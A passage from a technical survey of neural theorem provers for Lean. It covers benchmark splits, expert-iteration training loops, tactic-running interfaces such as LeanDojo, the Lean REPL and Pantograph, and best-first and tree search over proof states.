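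Kim Morrison worried that the split would favour "leaf" theorems, results about things that nobody else uses. Important lemmas appear in many proofs, so they are less likely to count as novel. Yang replied that a test theorem can share a premise with other theorems if those theorems are also in the test set. He added that the test theorems seemed harder in practice for `tidy`, GPT-4 and his own model.

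Heather Macbeth pointed out that this rule puts whole topics on one side of the split. She found that the test set had theorems from 449 of roughly 3,000 files, including nearly all of the convex analysis folder and nothing from the normed spaces folder. Yang agreed that the split probably encourages clustering. Macbeth suggested that such a benchmark might show how a prover would do on a new theory, which is reasonable to test but isn't what you would expect from the split's name.

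Yang then mentioned that, as another side effect, a proof consisting of a single tactic without a named premise, such as `simp` or `ring`, can only go into the training set. Jason Rute noted that this holds even when `simp` uses library lemmas implicitly, and he thought this restriction was a big reason the split is so much harder.

The results for `tidy` support Rute. `tidy` doesn't learn from training data, but its score still falls from 23.8% to 5.3%, so the fall must come from which theorems the split selects. ReProver's fall from 51.2% to 26.3% therefore reflects both less copying and fewer easy theorems, and can't all be attributed to memorisation. Comparing two provers on the same split is still fair.

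Junyan Xu proposed a milder rule, under which no single training proof may use all the premises of a test proof. The test set could then include a theorem that combines techniques from two known proofs. Yang said this split would be easy to make, and also mentioned training on old theorems and testing on newer ones. Kripner and Straka used a simpler split for NanoProof, holding out the last 10% of Mathlib's files, which at least keeps theorems from the same file together.

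### Training on the prover's own proofs

Since human proofs are scarce, most later systems generate their own training data through expert iteration:

1. The prover, meaning the generator together with its search, attempts a large set of statements.
2. Lean checks the proofs it finds, and the program keeps the state and tactic of each step in the successful ones.
3. The generator trains on these new pairs, usually mixed with human ones.
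4. The improved prover attempts the statements again.

In expert iteration, the "expert" is the generator combined with search, which can prove theorems that the generator's first guesses would miss. The method is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof. It needs theorem statements but not human proofs.

The statements must be of the right difficulty. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover learns nothing from a theorem that is too hard for it. Polu and colleagues proposed training on statements of varied difficulty, so that the prover can solve the easy ones, learn from them, and then solve harder ones.

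*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* tested the idea on 5,600 inequalities that a program generated by combining known inequalities to different depths. The model received proofs only for some separate, easy examples. With training between rounds of search, the prover eventually solved just 6 of the 800 statements at the greatest depth, but the same searches without training solved none.

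On Mathlib theorems, eight more rounds raised pass@1 from 56.3% to 62.6%, and by then the prover had generated more than 90% of the training data. Its proofs of the training theorems went from an average of 4.8 tactics to 4.0. The Mathlib test used a random split, so Yang's objection applies to it. Progress on competition problems was slower. Polu and colleagues formalised 327 textbook and competition problems by hand as extra practice, and pass@1 on the MiniF2F test set rose from 25.9% before the loop to 29.6%.

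Writing statements by hand doesn't scale, so later groups turned to autoformalisation, in which a language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The translations can contain mistakes, and some of the resulting statements are false, so Wu and colleagues tried to prove each statement and also its negation. They ran this on 82,275 autoformalised problems, first with a limit of 50 seconds per problem and later with up to an hour. They proved 13.1% of the statements and disproved 3.9%.

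Only 1.5% of the 21,364 CPU days went to problems that the prover eventually settled, so Wu and colleagues trained a critic, a model that scores how promising a state is. It was trained on pairs of states. In some pairs, both states lie on a successful proof, and the critic should score the one closer to the end higher. In others, one state lies on the successful path and the other is a sibling that led nowhere, and the critic should score the first higher. They used the critic to rank the unsolved statements and kept searching only on the more promising half.

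A generator can also write informal reasoning before each tactic. In *Lean-STaR* (2024), expert iteration on plain state–tactic pairs reached 43.0% on MiniF2F, and the version trained to write this reasoning reached 45.4%.

### Choosing which steps to learn from

A prover that trains on everything it finds eventually stops improving. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...*, had this problem with BFS-Prover-V2, which practised on about 3 million autoformalised statements and ran about 10 million searches per round. To remedy this, they filtered the data one tactic at a time.

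The filter scores each tactic by its training loss, −log p(tactic | state), which is higher for tactics to which the model assigns lower probability. Xin and colleagues plot this loss for all the tactics from a round and discard both ends of the distribution. Tactics at the low end, such as routine simplifications, already have probability near 1, so the model has little left to learn from them. Tactics at the high end were more often clumsy than brilliant in the cases they examined, such as a powerful tactic with many unnecessary arguments on an easy problem. The cut-offs move with the model, so a tactic that was too improbable in one round may be useful in a later one.

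When progress stalls, Xin and colleagues start again with a fresh model. They first have the current prover re-solve every problem from earlier rounds, and because it has improved, its new proofs are often shorter. They then filter these proofs more strictly than usual and train a general pretrained model on them. The new model's score drops at first, then passes the previous best once expert iteration resumes. They think the old model had fallen into fixed patterns, such as relying on certain tactics, that kept it from finding new kinds of proof.

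With these methods, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems over all its attempts, up from 73.0% for the previous version. The results are for the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the filter's contribution.

These loops train the generator only on steps from finished proofs, so it learns nothing from good steps in failed attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a finer training signal for models that write whole proofs. The method splits each proof into tactics and counts a tactic as verified if Lean reports no error for it, even if the proof fails later. This gives far more feedback per attempt, but a tactic can run without error and still not advance the proof.

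### NanoProof's loop

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof's 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code from the web, and then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The same model learns both to write tactics and to predict how much of the proof remains. An extra training phase on Lean code from GitHub didn't help.

The self-improvement loop then draws from 96,967 autoformalised statements. A component called the matchmaker picks which statement to attempt next. After a few attempts at a statement, the matchmaker becomes less likely to pick it if the prover has solved it several times in a row or has never solved it, so most of the effort goes to problems the prover solves only some of the time. The matchmaker is also less likely to pick statements with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof is possible.

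Steps from successful proofs go into a replay buffer that holds up to 250,000 recent ones. The system collects 100 new steps, updates the model twice on samples from the buffer, and repeats. Human-written steps from Mathlib make up 10% of the training data throughout, which keeps training stable.

Before storing a proof, the program tries to shorten it. It removes a tactic and checks whether the next one still works on the earlier state. If the rest of the proof goes through, the tactic was unnecessary, and the program starts again from the top, because one removal can make another possible. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof, that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), went from 30 tactics to three:

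```
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
ring_nf
norm_num
```

Most of the other 27 tactics were rewrites that moved terms around, and without this step the model would have learned to imitate them.

When the program samples a proof from the buffer, it also randomly renames and reorders the hypotheses and adjusts the tactics to match. This gives the model several mathematically equivalent versions of one example, which discourages it from relying on particular names.

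After 45 hours, three separate runs averaged 51.3% on the MiniF2F validation problems. Kripner and Straka didn't have the compute to test simplification or augmentation separately, so it is unknown how much each one helps.

### Longer tactics after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues published the newest result for a step-by-step prover in November 2026. They trained their generator on Lean code and human proofs, then ran five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems. The number of search steps per attempt doubled from each stage to the next, from 512 to 8,192. With 32 attempts per problem, the prover solved 62.3% of MiniF2F test problems before the first stage and 79.9% after the last.

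| Prover | Statements to practise on | Reported cost of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues, 2022 | About 31,000, from Mathlib, generated inequalities and textbooks | About 2,000 GPU days |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 82,275, autoformalised | 21,364 CPU days, plus GPUs |
| Xin and colleagues, 2025 | About 3 million, autoformalised | About 10 million searches per round |
| Kripner and Straka, 2026 | 96,967, autoformalised | 45 hours on four GPU accelerators |
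| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | About 25,000, from competitions | 60 GPU days |

These amounts of computation are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs, but all are small next to what AlphaProof, a closed system from Google DeepMind, used. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone took about 17,000 times as much computation as all their work on NanoProof.

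Wang and colleagues also compared the model's proofs of 151 problems that it could solve both before and after reinforcement learning. The average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the median tactic length grew from 19 characters to 66. The share of tactics that used `<;>` to combine several tactics rose from 2.9% to 23.9%, and Lean's median time to run one tactic rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds.

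Some of this is real progress, since the later model more often states and proves useful intermediate claims. But the training objective also gives every tactic the same penalty, however much work it does, so a model can lower a proof's total penalty by packing more into each tactic. This works against data preparation tools like LeanTree, which split Mathlib's tactics into small steps.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for a tactic's running time or length. NanoProof's reward also favours short proofs, but Kripner and Straka cap each tactic at 24 tokens, which leaves little room to combine several steps into one.

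## The interface that runs a tactic

The interface first has to open the theorem at the right place, with the imports, notation and earlier theorems that its human author had. It then has to run the generator's tactics on a proof state and return either the new state or an error for each one. It also has to allow backtracking, which means running a tactic on any earlier state, because a generator proposes many tactics for each state and all of them have to start from that state.

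Lean's own interface for editors is poorly suited to proof search. Aniva, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pantograph* that it relies on the position of a cursor in a file, so a search program would have to track text positions it doesn't otherwise need. Several groups have therefore written interfaces for programs instead of people.

### LeanDojo's two calls

Yang and colleagues need only two functions for tactic proofs. `initialize(theorem)` returns the theorem's first proof state, and `run_tac(state, tactic)` runs a tactic on a state and returns the result. The caller can backtrack without a separate command by passing `run_tac` any state it has already received. Restricting the interface to tactics doesn't rule out any proofs, since `exact X` turns any proof term X into a tactic.

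Other tools provide the same two operations. For example, Lean4Kit, which Xiong, Lv and colleagues (2025) built to generate new theorems about combinatorics, has `get_init_state` and `run_tactic`.

According to LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo*, `run_tac` can return four kinds of result:

- `TacticState`: the tactic worked and goals remain. The result contains the text of the goals and a number that identifies the state.
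- `ProofFinished`: no goals remain.
- `LeanError`: the tactic failed. The result contains Lean's error message.
- `ProofGivenUp`: the tactic used `sorry`.

A failed tactic doesn't affect the states that already exist, so the search can try another tactic. The 2023 paper treats a timeout as another error result, but the current code raises a Python exception for a timeout or a crash, and the search program has to catch it. A crash also destroys every state stored in that Lean process.

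### A tactic that waits for input

LeanDojo's way of opening a theorem at the right place is to edit the file that contains it. LeanDojo's *Getting Started* uses a small file with a theorem called `hello_world`, which states that a + b + c = a + c + b. When a program asks to prove this theorem, LeanDojo makes a temporary copy of the file in the same folder and replaces the human proof:

```
import Lean4Repl

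open Nat (add_assoc add_comm)

set_option maxHeartbeats 0 in
theorem hello_world (a b c : Nat)
  : a + b + c = a + c + b := by
  lean_dojo_repl
  sorry

theorem foo (a : Nat) : a + 1 = Nat.succ a := by rfl
```

The first line imports LeanDojo's code, and the `set_option` line turns off Lean's limit on how much work a proof may take. The important change is `lean_dojo_repl`, which Lean runs like any other tactic. LeanDojo starts Lean on this copy, and Lean processes it from the top, so everything above the theorem is already in the environment when Lean reaches it.

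Lean then runs `lean_dojo_repl`. An ordinary tactic would change the goal and finish, but this one prints the current proof state and waits for input. The Python program sends it one line at a time, such as:

```
{"sid": 0, "cmd": "rw [add_assoc]"}
```

Here `sid` is the number of a stored state and `cmd` is the tactic to run on it. The reply contains either an error or a new state with its own number. Lean keeps the actual states, with their metavariables and partial proof terms, and the Python program handles only numbers and text.

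This design came out of a problem with lean-gym, the Lean 3 interface that Polu and colleagues had introduced for their own prover. lean-gym ran as a standalone program and rebuilt the theorem's surroundings from outside, but it mishandled namespaces, the prefixes like `nat` in `nat.mod_self`. When a theorem sits inside a namespace, Lean prefers that namespace's own definitions if a short name is ambiguous. lean-gym only opened the namespace, which makes the short names available but doesn't give them priority. Lean could then attach a short name to the wrong definition, so lean-gym rejected some correct proofs. Yang and colleagues reused part of lean-gym's code but moved it into a tactic, so that Lean itself sets up the surroundings.

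A program using LeanDojo has to trace a whole project before it can open any theorem in it. Each theorem also needs its own Lean process, which has to process the part of the file above that theorem. LeanDojo can't open theorems that use the keyword `where` or files that don't load Lean's basic definitions.

The temporary file never contains the finished proof, because the tactics come from outside Lean while it is running. LeanDojo's separate `check_proof` function writes a complete proof into another copy of the file and compiles it. It rejects the proof if compilation fails or if Lean warns about a `sorry` in the proof's lines.

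### A session with a failure and a wrong turn

The tutorial proves `hello_world` with one tactic that combines three rewrites. A prover that does the rewrites one at a time, and makes mistakes along the way, would have a session like this:

```
s0 = initialize(hello_world)
       ⊢ a + b + c = a + c + b

run_tac(s0, "rw [add_comm b]")
       LeanError: found nothing of the form b + _

s1 = run_tac(s0, "rw [add_comm]")
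       ⊢ c + (a + b) = a + c + b

s2 = run_tac(s0, "rw [add_assoc]")
       ⊢ a + (b + c) = a + c + b

s3 = run_tac(s2, "rw [add_comm b]")
       ⊢ a + (c + b) = a + c + b

run_tac(s3, "rw [← add_assoc]")
       ProofFinished
```

The first tactic is meant to swap b with whatever comes after it. It fails because Lean reads a + b + c as (a + b) + c, which contains no sum with b on the left. (The error message is a paraphrase.) The search still has `s0`, so it tries `rw [add_comm]`, which swaps the two sides of the first sum that Lean finds. This works but only moves c to the front.

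The search could continue from `s1`, but it returns to `s0` and regroups the sum with `add_assoc`. The goal now contains `b + c`, so `rw [add_comm b]`, which failed at the start, succeeds. The last rewrite uses `add_assoc` from right to left, as the arrow indicates. Both sides are then identical, so `rw` closes the goal.

Running `rw [add_comm]` again on `s1` would swap the sum back and produce a state with the same text as `s0` but a new number. LeanDojo compares states by their text and ignores the numbers, so a search program can recognise that it has returned to an earlier state. Two different states can occasionally match, because Lean leaves some details out when it prints a goal.

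### The Lean REPL

The Lean REPL, which the Lean community maintains, runs Lean code that the caller sends instead of looking for a theorem in a file. Kim Morrison announced it in April 2023, in *REPL for Lean 4*, as a primitive tool that accepts commands in JSON, a standard text format for data.

Each reply to a command includes a number for the resulting environment. A later command can name that number to run in the same environment, or name an older one to undo everything since. To work on a theorem, the caller sends the code that comes before it, then the statement with `sorry` as its proof. The REPL reports each `sorry` as a proof state that tactics can act on. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 ≤ 5, with positions, warnings and labels left out. Each line that contains `cmd` or `tactic` is a request, and the reply is indented below it:

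```
{"cmd": "example : 1 + 1 = 2 ∧ 2 ≤ 5 := by sorry"}
    {"sorries": [{"proofState": 0, "goal": "⊢ 1 + 1 = 2 ∧ 2 ≤ 5"}], "env": 0}

{"tactic": "constructor", "proofState": 0}
    {"proofState": 1, "goals": ["⊢ 1 + 1 = 2", "⊢ 2 ≤ 5"]}

{"tactic": "rfl", "proofState": 1}
    {"proofState": 2, "goals": ["⊢ 2 ≤ 5"]}

{"tactic": "decide", "proofState": 2}
    {"proofState": 3, "goals": []}
```

`constructor` splits the claim in two, `rfl` proves an equation whose sides compute to the same value, and `decide` proves a claim that Lean can check by calculation. An empty list of goals means the proof is finished. The `proofState` number works like `sid` in LeanDojo, so the caller could return to state 1 at any time and try another tactic.

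*A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, the tool's page on Lean's package index, Reservoir, still labels this tactic mode experimental. It also says the REPL can't do anything with a completed proof state, so the caller has to send the full proof as an ordinary command for the final check.

The REPL can also read a whole file and list each tactic with the goals before it and a `proofState` number. A search can therefore start halfway through a human proof, which is useful for testing whether a prover can finish it.

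LeanInteract is a Python package that installs and runs the REPL. The user names a Lean version and any libraries, such as Mathlib, and LeanInteract builds a temporary project that contains them. Its states and replies are the same as the REPL's. LeanInteract's documentation recommends Pantograph's Python package for more control over a proof.

### One state or separate goals

The REPL's reply to `constructor` lists two goals but gives them a single proof-state number. LeanDojo returns all the goals as one block of text, which its Python code splits into separate goals. In both tools a tactic runs on the whole state, but most tactics act only on the main goal, so the other goals stay open until later tactics address them.

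This is enough for a search that treats each proof state as a unit, but it can waste work. In the gcd proof, a prover using LeanDojo has to finish the zero goal before it can start on the successor goal. If the successor goal were false, the prover would still do all the work on the zero goal first. Each partial attempt at the zero goal also produces a new state that contains another copy of the successor goal.

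Pantograph gives each goal its own number. In its Python package, a call to run a tactic takes the state, the goal and the tactic, as Pantograph's *Goals and Tactics* shows. By default, the other goals carry over to the next state, much as in LeanDojo. If the caller turns off this automatic mode, the next state contains only the goals that the tactic produced, and the rest become dormant. The command `goal.continue` brings dormant goals back, and the proof isn't complete until they are all solved.

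Aniva and colleagues illustrate this with 2 ≤ 5, the example that shows why some goals depend on each other. Applying transitivity produces three goals, one of which is to choose the middle number:

```
?1 : 2 ≤ ?z
?2 : ?z ≤ 5
?z : ℕ
```

With automatic mode off, the caller can start with `?z` and run `exact 3` on it. The resulting state has no goals, although the proof isn't finished. `goal.continue` then brings back `?1` and `?2`, which are now 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5. They no longer share a metavariable, and `decide` proves each one.

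Pantograph reports which goals share a metavariable but leaves the order of work to the caller. LeanTree's interface, which Kripner and Straka use in NanoProof, separates the goals itself. It builds on the Lean REPL and returns a list of states after each tactic, keeping goals together in one state only if they share a metavariable, as in LeanTree's dataset. A factorised search can then treat each state as a separate problem without handling metavariables. LeanTree also has the kernel check the new part of the proof term after each tactic.

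That convenience makes LeanTree somewhat less flexible than Pantograph. With Pantograph, a caller could start with whichever coupled goal would settle the shared value, as in the example above. LeanTree passes the coupled goals to the generator as a single state, so the generator has to find a tactic that resolves the dependency.

### Running part of a tactic

Separate goals also make it possible to run an unfinished tactic. Aniva and colleagues say that LeanDojo can run a `calc` block, which is a chain of equations, only as a whole, while Pantograph accepts one line at a time. Given the goal `a + b = b + c` and the line `a + b = a + a`, Pantograph returns the remaining goal, `a + a = b + c`. This goal is false in general, and the caller can notice that before writing the rest of the chain. Pantograph can also run unfinished `conv` blocks.

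When a tactic leaves a gap that Lean can't fill, Lean's editor interface shows the error "don't know how to synthesize placeholder". Pantograph instead turns the gap into another goal because, according to its *Introduction*, a search shouldn't stop at this point.

Pantograph can also turn a draft of a complete proof into a list of goals. A language model writes the main steps and puts `sorry` in place of the details it leaves out. Pantograph then finds each `sorry` and returns its goal, with the hypotheses available there. Aniva and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a general model, without further training. GPT-4o wrote a proof in ordinary language and then a Lean sketch, and the researchers tried to fill the gaps with the tactics `aesop`, `simp` and `linarith`. This proved 14.7% of the MiniF2F test problems with one sketch per problem, and 28.4% with three. These scores are low by current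 standards, but the experiment needed no tactic generator.

The Lean REPL can do part of this, because a `sorry` inside a tactic gives the caller a new proof state for that gap. However, the REPL doesn't pass what happens in one gap back to the others, which has caused trouble when it tries to check the whole proof.

Pantograph is weaker at handling the code around a theorem. It can add a finished proof to the environment for later theorems to use, but not while another proof is incomplete. Kripner and Straka find it poorly suited to building up a file in which definitions and theorems depend on one another. Pantograph also can't combine branches of a proof that two machines have completed separately.

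### Where the states are stored

The interfaces described so far are stateful: a running Lean process stores the proof states, and the caller refers to them by number. A number takes almost no space to send, and returning to an earlier state is immediate. But the numbers are valid only within one process, so a second machine that takes over part of the search must first rebuild the state, for instance by opening the theorem again and replaying every tactic that led there.

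Stored states also take up memory, and a long search can produce thousands of them. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2025), LeanInteract's developer Auguste Poiroux suggested a modified REPL that can discard them. The standard REPL can save a state to a file for another process to load. In *Lean Repl Cryogenics*, Patel (2025) cloned a whole running REPL.

A stateless interface doesn't depend on any one process to store a proof state. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu et al., 2025) describes LooKeng, a stateless Python interface that ByteDance built for its prover. It is based on the Lean REPL and provides the functions `init_state`, `run_tac` and `verify_proof`. Several LooKeng instances can work on the same state at once, so a service can pass each request to whichever instance is free. According to the paper, LooKeng handles thousands of requests at the same time.

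LooKeng's stateless design also makes it easier to control memory. LooKeng monitors how much memory Lean uses and shuts down any process that exceeds a limit. In a stateful interface, shutting down a process would destroy every state in it. The paper doesn't explain what a LooKeng state contains, so it's unclear how much time each call spends rebuilding one.

Chen and colleagues did not use LeanDojo, objecting that it supported only earlier versions of Lean 4 and required a Lean repository for every interaction, which is impractical at the scale of their training. Their prover also writes whole proofs, so its basic request is to check a complete piece of code. A stateless service suits this because the check needs no earlier proof state. The choice is harder for a step-by-step prover, which makes many small requests that each continue from an earlier one. LeanTree offers a compromise, with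 a pool of Lean processes that a program can reach over a network, so they can run on separate machines from the model.

| Interface | Where the states are | What a successful tactic returns | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-gym | A standalone Lean 3 process | One block of text | Inactive by 2023 |
| LeanDojo | A Lean process running the theorem's own file | One block of text | Deprecated in favour of LeanDojo-v2 |
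| Lean REPL | A Lean process, with optional copies on disk | One state with a list of goals | Available, with an experimental tactic mode |
| LeanInteract | The REPL process that it starts | The same as the REPL | Available as a Python package |
| Pantograph | A Lean process | One state with separately numbered goals | Available, with each release tied to one Lean version |
| LeanTree | A pool of Lean processes | A list of independent states | Available, and in use in NanoProof |
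| LooKeng | Not tied to one process | Not specified in the paper | Described in 2025, with support for several Lean versions |

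## Searching for a complete proof

An interface can run any tactic on any state it has stored, so a prover needs a rule for choosing which state to work on next. The simplest prover always continues from the newest state. It gets one tactic from the generator, runs it, and repeats until the proof is complete or Lean returns an error.

A prover that runs one generated tactic after another, without trying alternatives, rarely gets far. In the searches that Wang and colleagues logged, Lean accepted 58.1% of their generator's tactics before reinforcement learning and 35.0% afterwards, when the tactics were longer. At 58.1%, if each tactic succeeded independently, five in a row would all run about 7% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.4%.

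A tactic that runs can also turn a true goal into a false one. Lean gives no warning when this happens, and all later work on the resulting state is useless. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* contrasts this with chess, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game. A search guards against both problems by collecting several tactics for each state and keeping the unused ones to try later.

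### Best-first search

Most open step-by-step provers, including ReProver, use best-first search. To expand a state means to generate tactics for it and run them. The algorithm keeps a queue of states that it hasn't expanded yet:

1. Put the theorem's first proof state in the queue with a score of 0.
2. Take the state with the highest score out of the queue.
3. Generate candidate tactics for it, each with its log-probability under the model.
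4. Run every candidate in Lean and discard those that fail. If one leaves no goals, stop, because the tactics on the path to it form a proof.
5. Give each new state its parent's score plus the log-probability of the tactic that produced it, and add it to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the queue is empty or the time has run out.

The score of a state is therefore a sum over the tactics a₁ to a_L that lead to it from the first state, s₀:

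```
score = log p(a₁ | s₀) + log p(a₂ | s₁) + … + log p(a_L | s_(L−1))
```

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the program always expands the state whose whole path is the most probable.

Yang and colleagues generate ReProver's 64 candidates per state with beam search, which extends the candidates in parallel, token by token, and keeps only the 64 most probable unfinished tactics at each position. The candidates all differ in their text, but the same state always produces the same 64. In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) take only two random samples per state. They compensate by attempting each theorem up to 2,048 times, and the random sampling gives each attempt a different search tree.

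### A worked ranking

Suppose the generator proposes two tactics for the first state. One has probability 0.5 and leads to state A, and the other has probability 0.3 and leads to state B. From A, a tactic with probability 0.2 leads to A1, and from B, a tactic with probability 0.6 leads to B1. The table shows the path probabilities, which put the paths in the same order as their logarithms would.

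| State expanded | States waiting afterwards |
|---|---|
| First state | A (0.50), B (0.30) |
| A | B (0.30), A1 (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10) |
| B | B1 (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18), A1 (0.10) |
| B1 | A1 (0.10) and anything B1 leads to |

After A, the program expands B instead of A1, because 0.30 is higher than 0.10. It then expands B1, because 0.18 is also higher than 0.10. If B1 has a tactic that finishes the proof, the search ends. If B1 is a dead end, the program expands A1 next. A prover that always followed the most probable tactic would have gone from A to A1 and never tried B.

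### The penalty on long proofs

Each extra tactic multiplies the path probability by a number below 1, so the score falls as the path gets longer. Suppose a tactic with probability 0.5 leads from B1 to a new state, B2. The path probability of B2 is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 of A1, so the program returns to A1, even though the tactic leading to B2 was two and a half times as probable as the one leading to A1. The search can therefore delay a long proof while it tries shorter paths that are still open.

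To offset the penalty, Xin, Xi and colleagues divide the score by L^α, where L is the number of tactics on the path and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the score is the sum of the tactics' log-probabilities, and with α = 1 it is their average.

| α | Score of A1 (2 tactics) | Score of B2 (3 tactics) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.30 | −2.41 | A1 |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | −1.39 | B2 |
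| 1 | −1.15 | −0.80 | B2 |

Too much correction can delay the search of other branches. With α = 1, A1 also scores above B (−1.20), so the program would follow A down to A1 before trying B. Xin, Xi and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main test, then pooled the proofs from runs with 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooling raised their result on the MiniF2F test problems from 70.8% to 73.0%, but it also meant more attempts per problem, so the increase doesn't measure how much the correction itself helps.

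A better generator also reduces the penalty on long proofs. A path of 16 tactics with probability 0.95 each has a probability of 0.44, which is higher than B's after one step. BFS-Prover's training searches all used α = 0, but in the sample that Xin, Xi and colleagues show, the average proof still grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one.

The successor system, BFS-Prover-V2, keeps best-first search and shortens the proofs it has to find. Xin and colleagues use a general reasoning model as a planner, which proposes intermediate claims as `have` statements. Several copies of the prover search for a proof of the first claim, and all stop when one succeeds. The program adds the proved claim to the hypotheses and moves on to the next claim. If the provers fail on a claim, the planner writes a new plan.

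Each claim gets its own search, with the score starting at 0, so a proof of 30 tactics might become five searches of six tactics each. Adding the planner raised the share of MiniF2F problems that the larger BFS-Prover-V2 model proved from 86.1% to 95.1%. The gain depends on which claims the planner chooses, since a false or useless claim wastes a whole search.

### Searching goals separately

Best-first search as described so far treats a proof state as one unit, so it has to close the goals in order, and the amount of search grows quickly with the number of goals. Kripner and Straka's example is the theorem that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, where splitting both numbers with `cases n <;> cases m` produces four goals.

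If the search finds two different proofs of each of the first three goals, it reaches the fourth goal in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 separate states and starts from scratch in each. The score also includes the probabilities of the tactics used on earlier goals, which are irrelevant to the current one. If the first three goals took three tactics each, and every tactic had probability 0.5, the prover begins the fourth with a path probability below 1 in 500.

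Factorised search avoids this by giving each independent goal its own node in an AND–OR tree. An OR node is a goal, and the prover needs only one tactic that works for it. An AND node stands for the set of goals that a tactic leaves behind, and the prover must close all of them. Part of the tree for `gcd_self` looks like this:

```
OR   ⊢ gcd n n = n
     ├─ rw [Nat.gcd_comm]
     │    └─ OR   ⊢ gcd n n = n
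     └─ cases n
          └─ AND
              ├─ OR   ⊢ gcd 0 0 = 0
              └─ OR   ⊢ gcd (n + 1) (n + 1) = n + 1
```

An OR node counts as solved once any of its tactics succeeds, and an AND node once every goal below it is solved. After the program closes one of the two goals under `cases n`, it never has to prove that goal again.

Different sequences of tactics can also lead to the same goal. HyperTree Proof Search stores such a goal once and lets several tactics point to it, so a proof of the goal counts for every sequence that reaches it. The search structure is then a graph instead of a tree, which makes loops harder to handle.

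### Goals that share a metavariable

An AND node is only valid if its goals are independent. The goals `2 ≤ ?m` and `?m ≤ 5` are not, because they share `?m`. If a program put them under an AND node, it could prove the first with `?m = 7` and the second with `?m = 0`, then mark the node as solved even though no single value of `?m` fits both proofs.

Factorised provers therefore keep such goals in one node until a tactic assigns `?m` a value. HyperTree Proof Search and NanoProof keep together only the goals that share a metavariable, while Wang and colleagues' prover keeps all of a state's goals together if any of them contains an unresolved metavariable, even goals unrelated to it. This rule is simpler and can't separate coupled goals by mistake, but it loses some of the benefit of factorising.

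### Critics and Monte Carlo tree search

The best-first score measures how probable the path to a state was, not how hard the remaining goals are. A critic estimates that difficulty. Wu and colleagues combined their critic with a best-first queue, and the factorised provers build one into Monte Carlo tree search.

In this method, the program repeats a three-stage pass, often called a simulation. It selects a route from the root down to goals it hasn't expanded, expands them, then sends the critic's estimates back up the route to update every tactic along it. The term "simulation" comes from older game programs that judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, replaced the random games with a neural network, and the theorem provers follow AlphaZero.

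At each goal, HyperTree Proof Search picks the tactic t with the highest value of this formula:

```
Q(t) + c · P(t) · √(visits to all tactics) / (1 + N(t))
```

Here Q(t) is the average value that earlier passes sent back through tactic t, P(t) is the probability of t under the generator, N(t) is the number of times the program has chosen t, and c is a constant. Suppose that c = 1 and that, in the first state of the worked ranking, the program has chosen A eight times with an average value of 0.1, and B once with a value of 0.3. A then scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 3/9 = 0.27 and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.75, so the program chooses B on the next pass.

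Tree search differs from best-first search mainly in how it uses later results. Poor results deep below a tactic make the program less likely to choose that tactic again, whereas in best-first search a state keeps the score it received when the program created it.

Lample and colleagues adapted the method to tactics that leave several goals, all of which need proofs. Each pass in HyperTree Proof Search continues into all of these goals, so it selects a partial proof tree instead of a single path. The critic estimates the probability that the prover can prove a goal. A solved goal has the value 1, a goal for which every sampled tactic has failed has the value 0, and a tactic that leaves several goals gets the product of their values.

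For `gcd_self`, suppose a pass selects `cases n` and expands both goals. One tactic closes the zero goal, giving it a value of 1, and the critic gives the successor goal 0.4. The pass sends 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 back to `cases n`. The next pass expands the goal that `unfold gcd` produced in the successor branch, and the critic gives it 0.6. This pass sends back 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the average for `cases n` is now 0.5. Multiplying the values assumes that the difficulty of each goal is independent of the other, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity.

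Another approach treats the search as a game between two players, one choosing tactics and the other choosing which goal to work on next. Lample and colleagues object that such a search can neglect a goal that looks easy but is impossible. Their own method examines every goal on each pass, which is practical because most tactics leave only one or two goals.

ABEL, a 2024 prover by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, made incremental improvements to the HyperTree Proof Search system and moved it from Lean 3 to Lean 4. AlphaProof is the best known of these systems because, together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at an International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Kripner and Straka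 modelled NanoProof's search on AlphaProof's.

NanoProof's critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof instead of the chance of finding one. When a tactic leaves several goals, only the deepest branch counts. In the gcd proof, the zero goal needs one more tactic and the successor goal needs three, so the depth after `cases n` is three, not four. This measure favors proofs that split into short independent branches. It ignores the number of branches, so a tactic that leaves ten goals of depth three gets the same value as a tactic that leaves one.

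Wang and colleagues use a similar cost. At an AND node, their program picks one unsolved goal per pass, favouring those the critic rates hardest. The whole search loop runs inside Lean as a tactic, so it can save and restore Lean's proof states directly. Only the calls to the neural networks leave the process.

### When the first tactics fail

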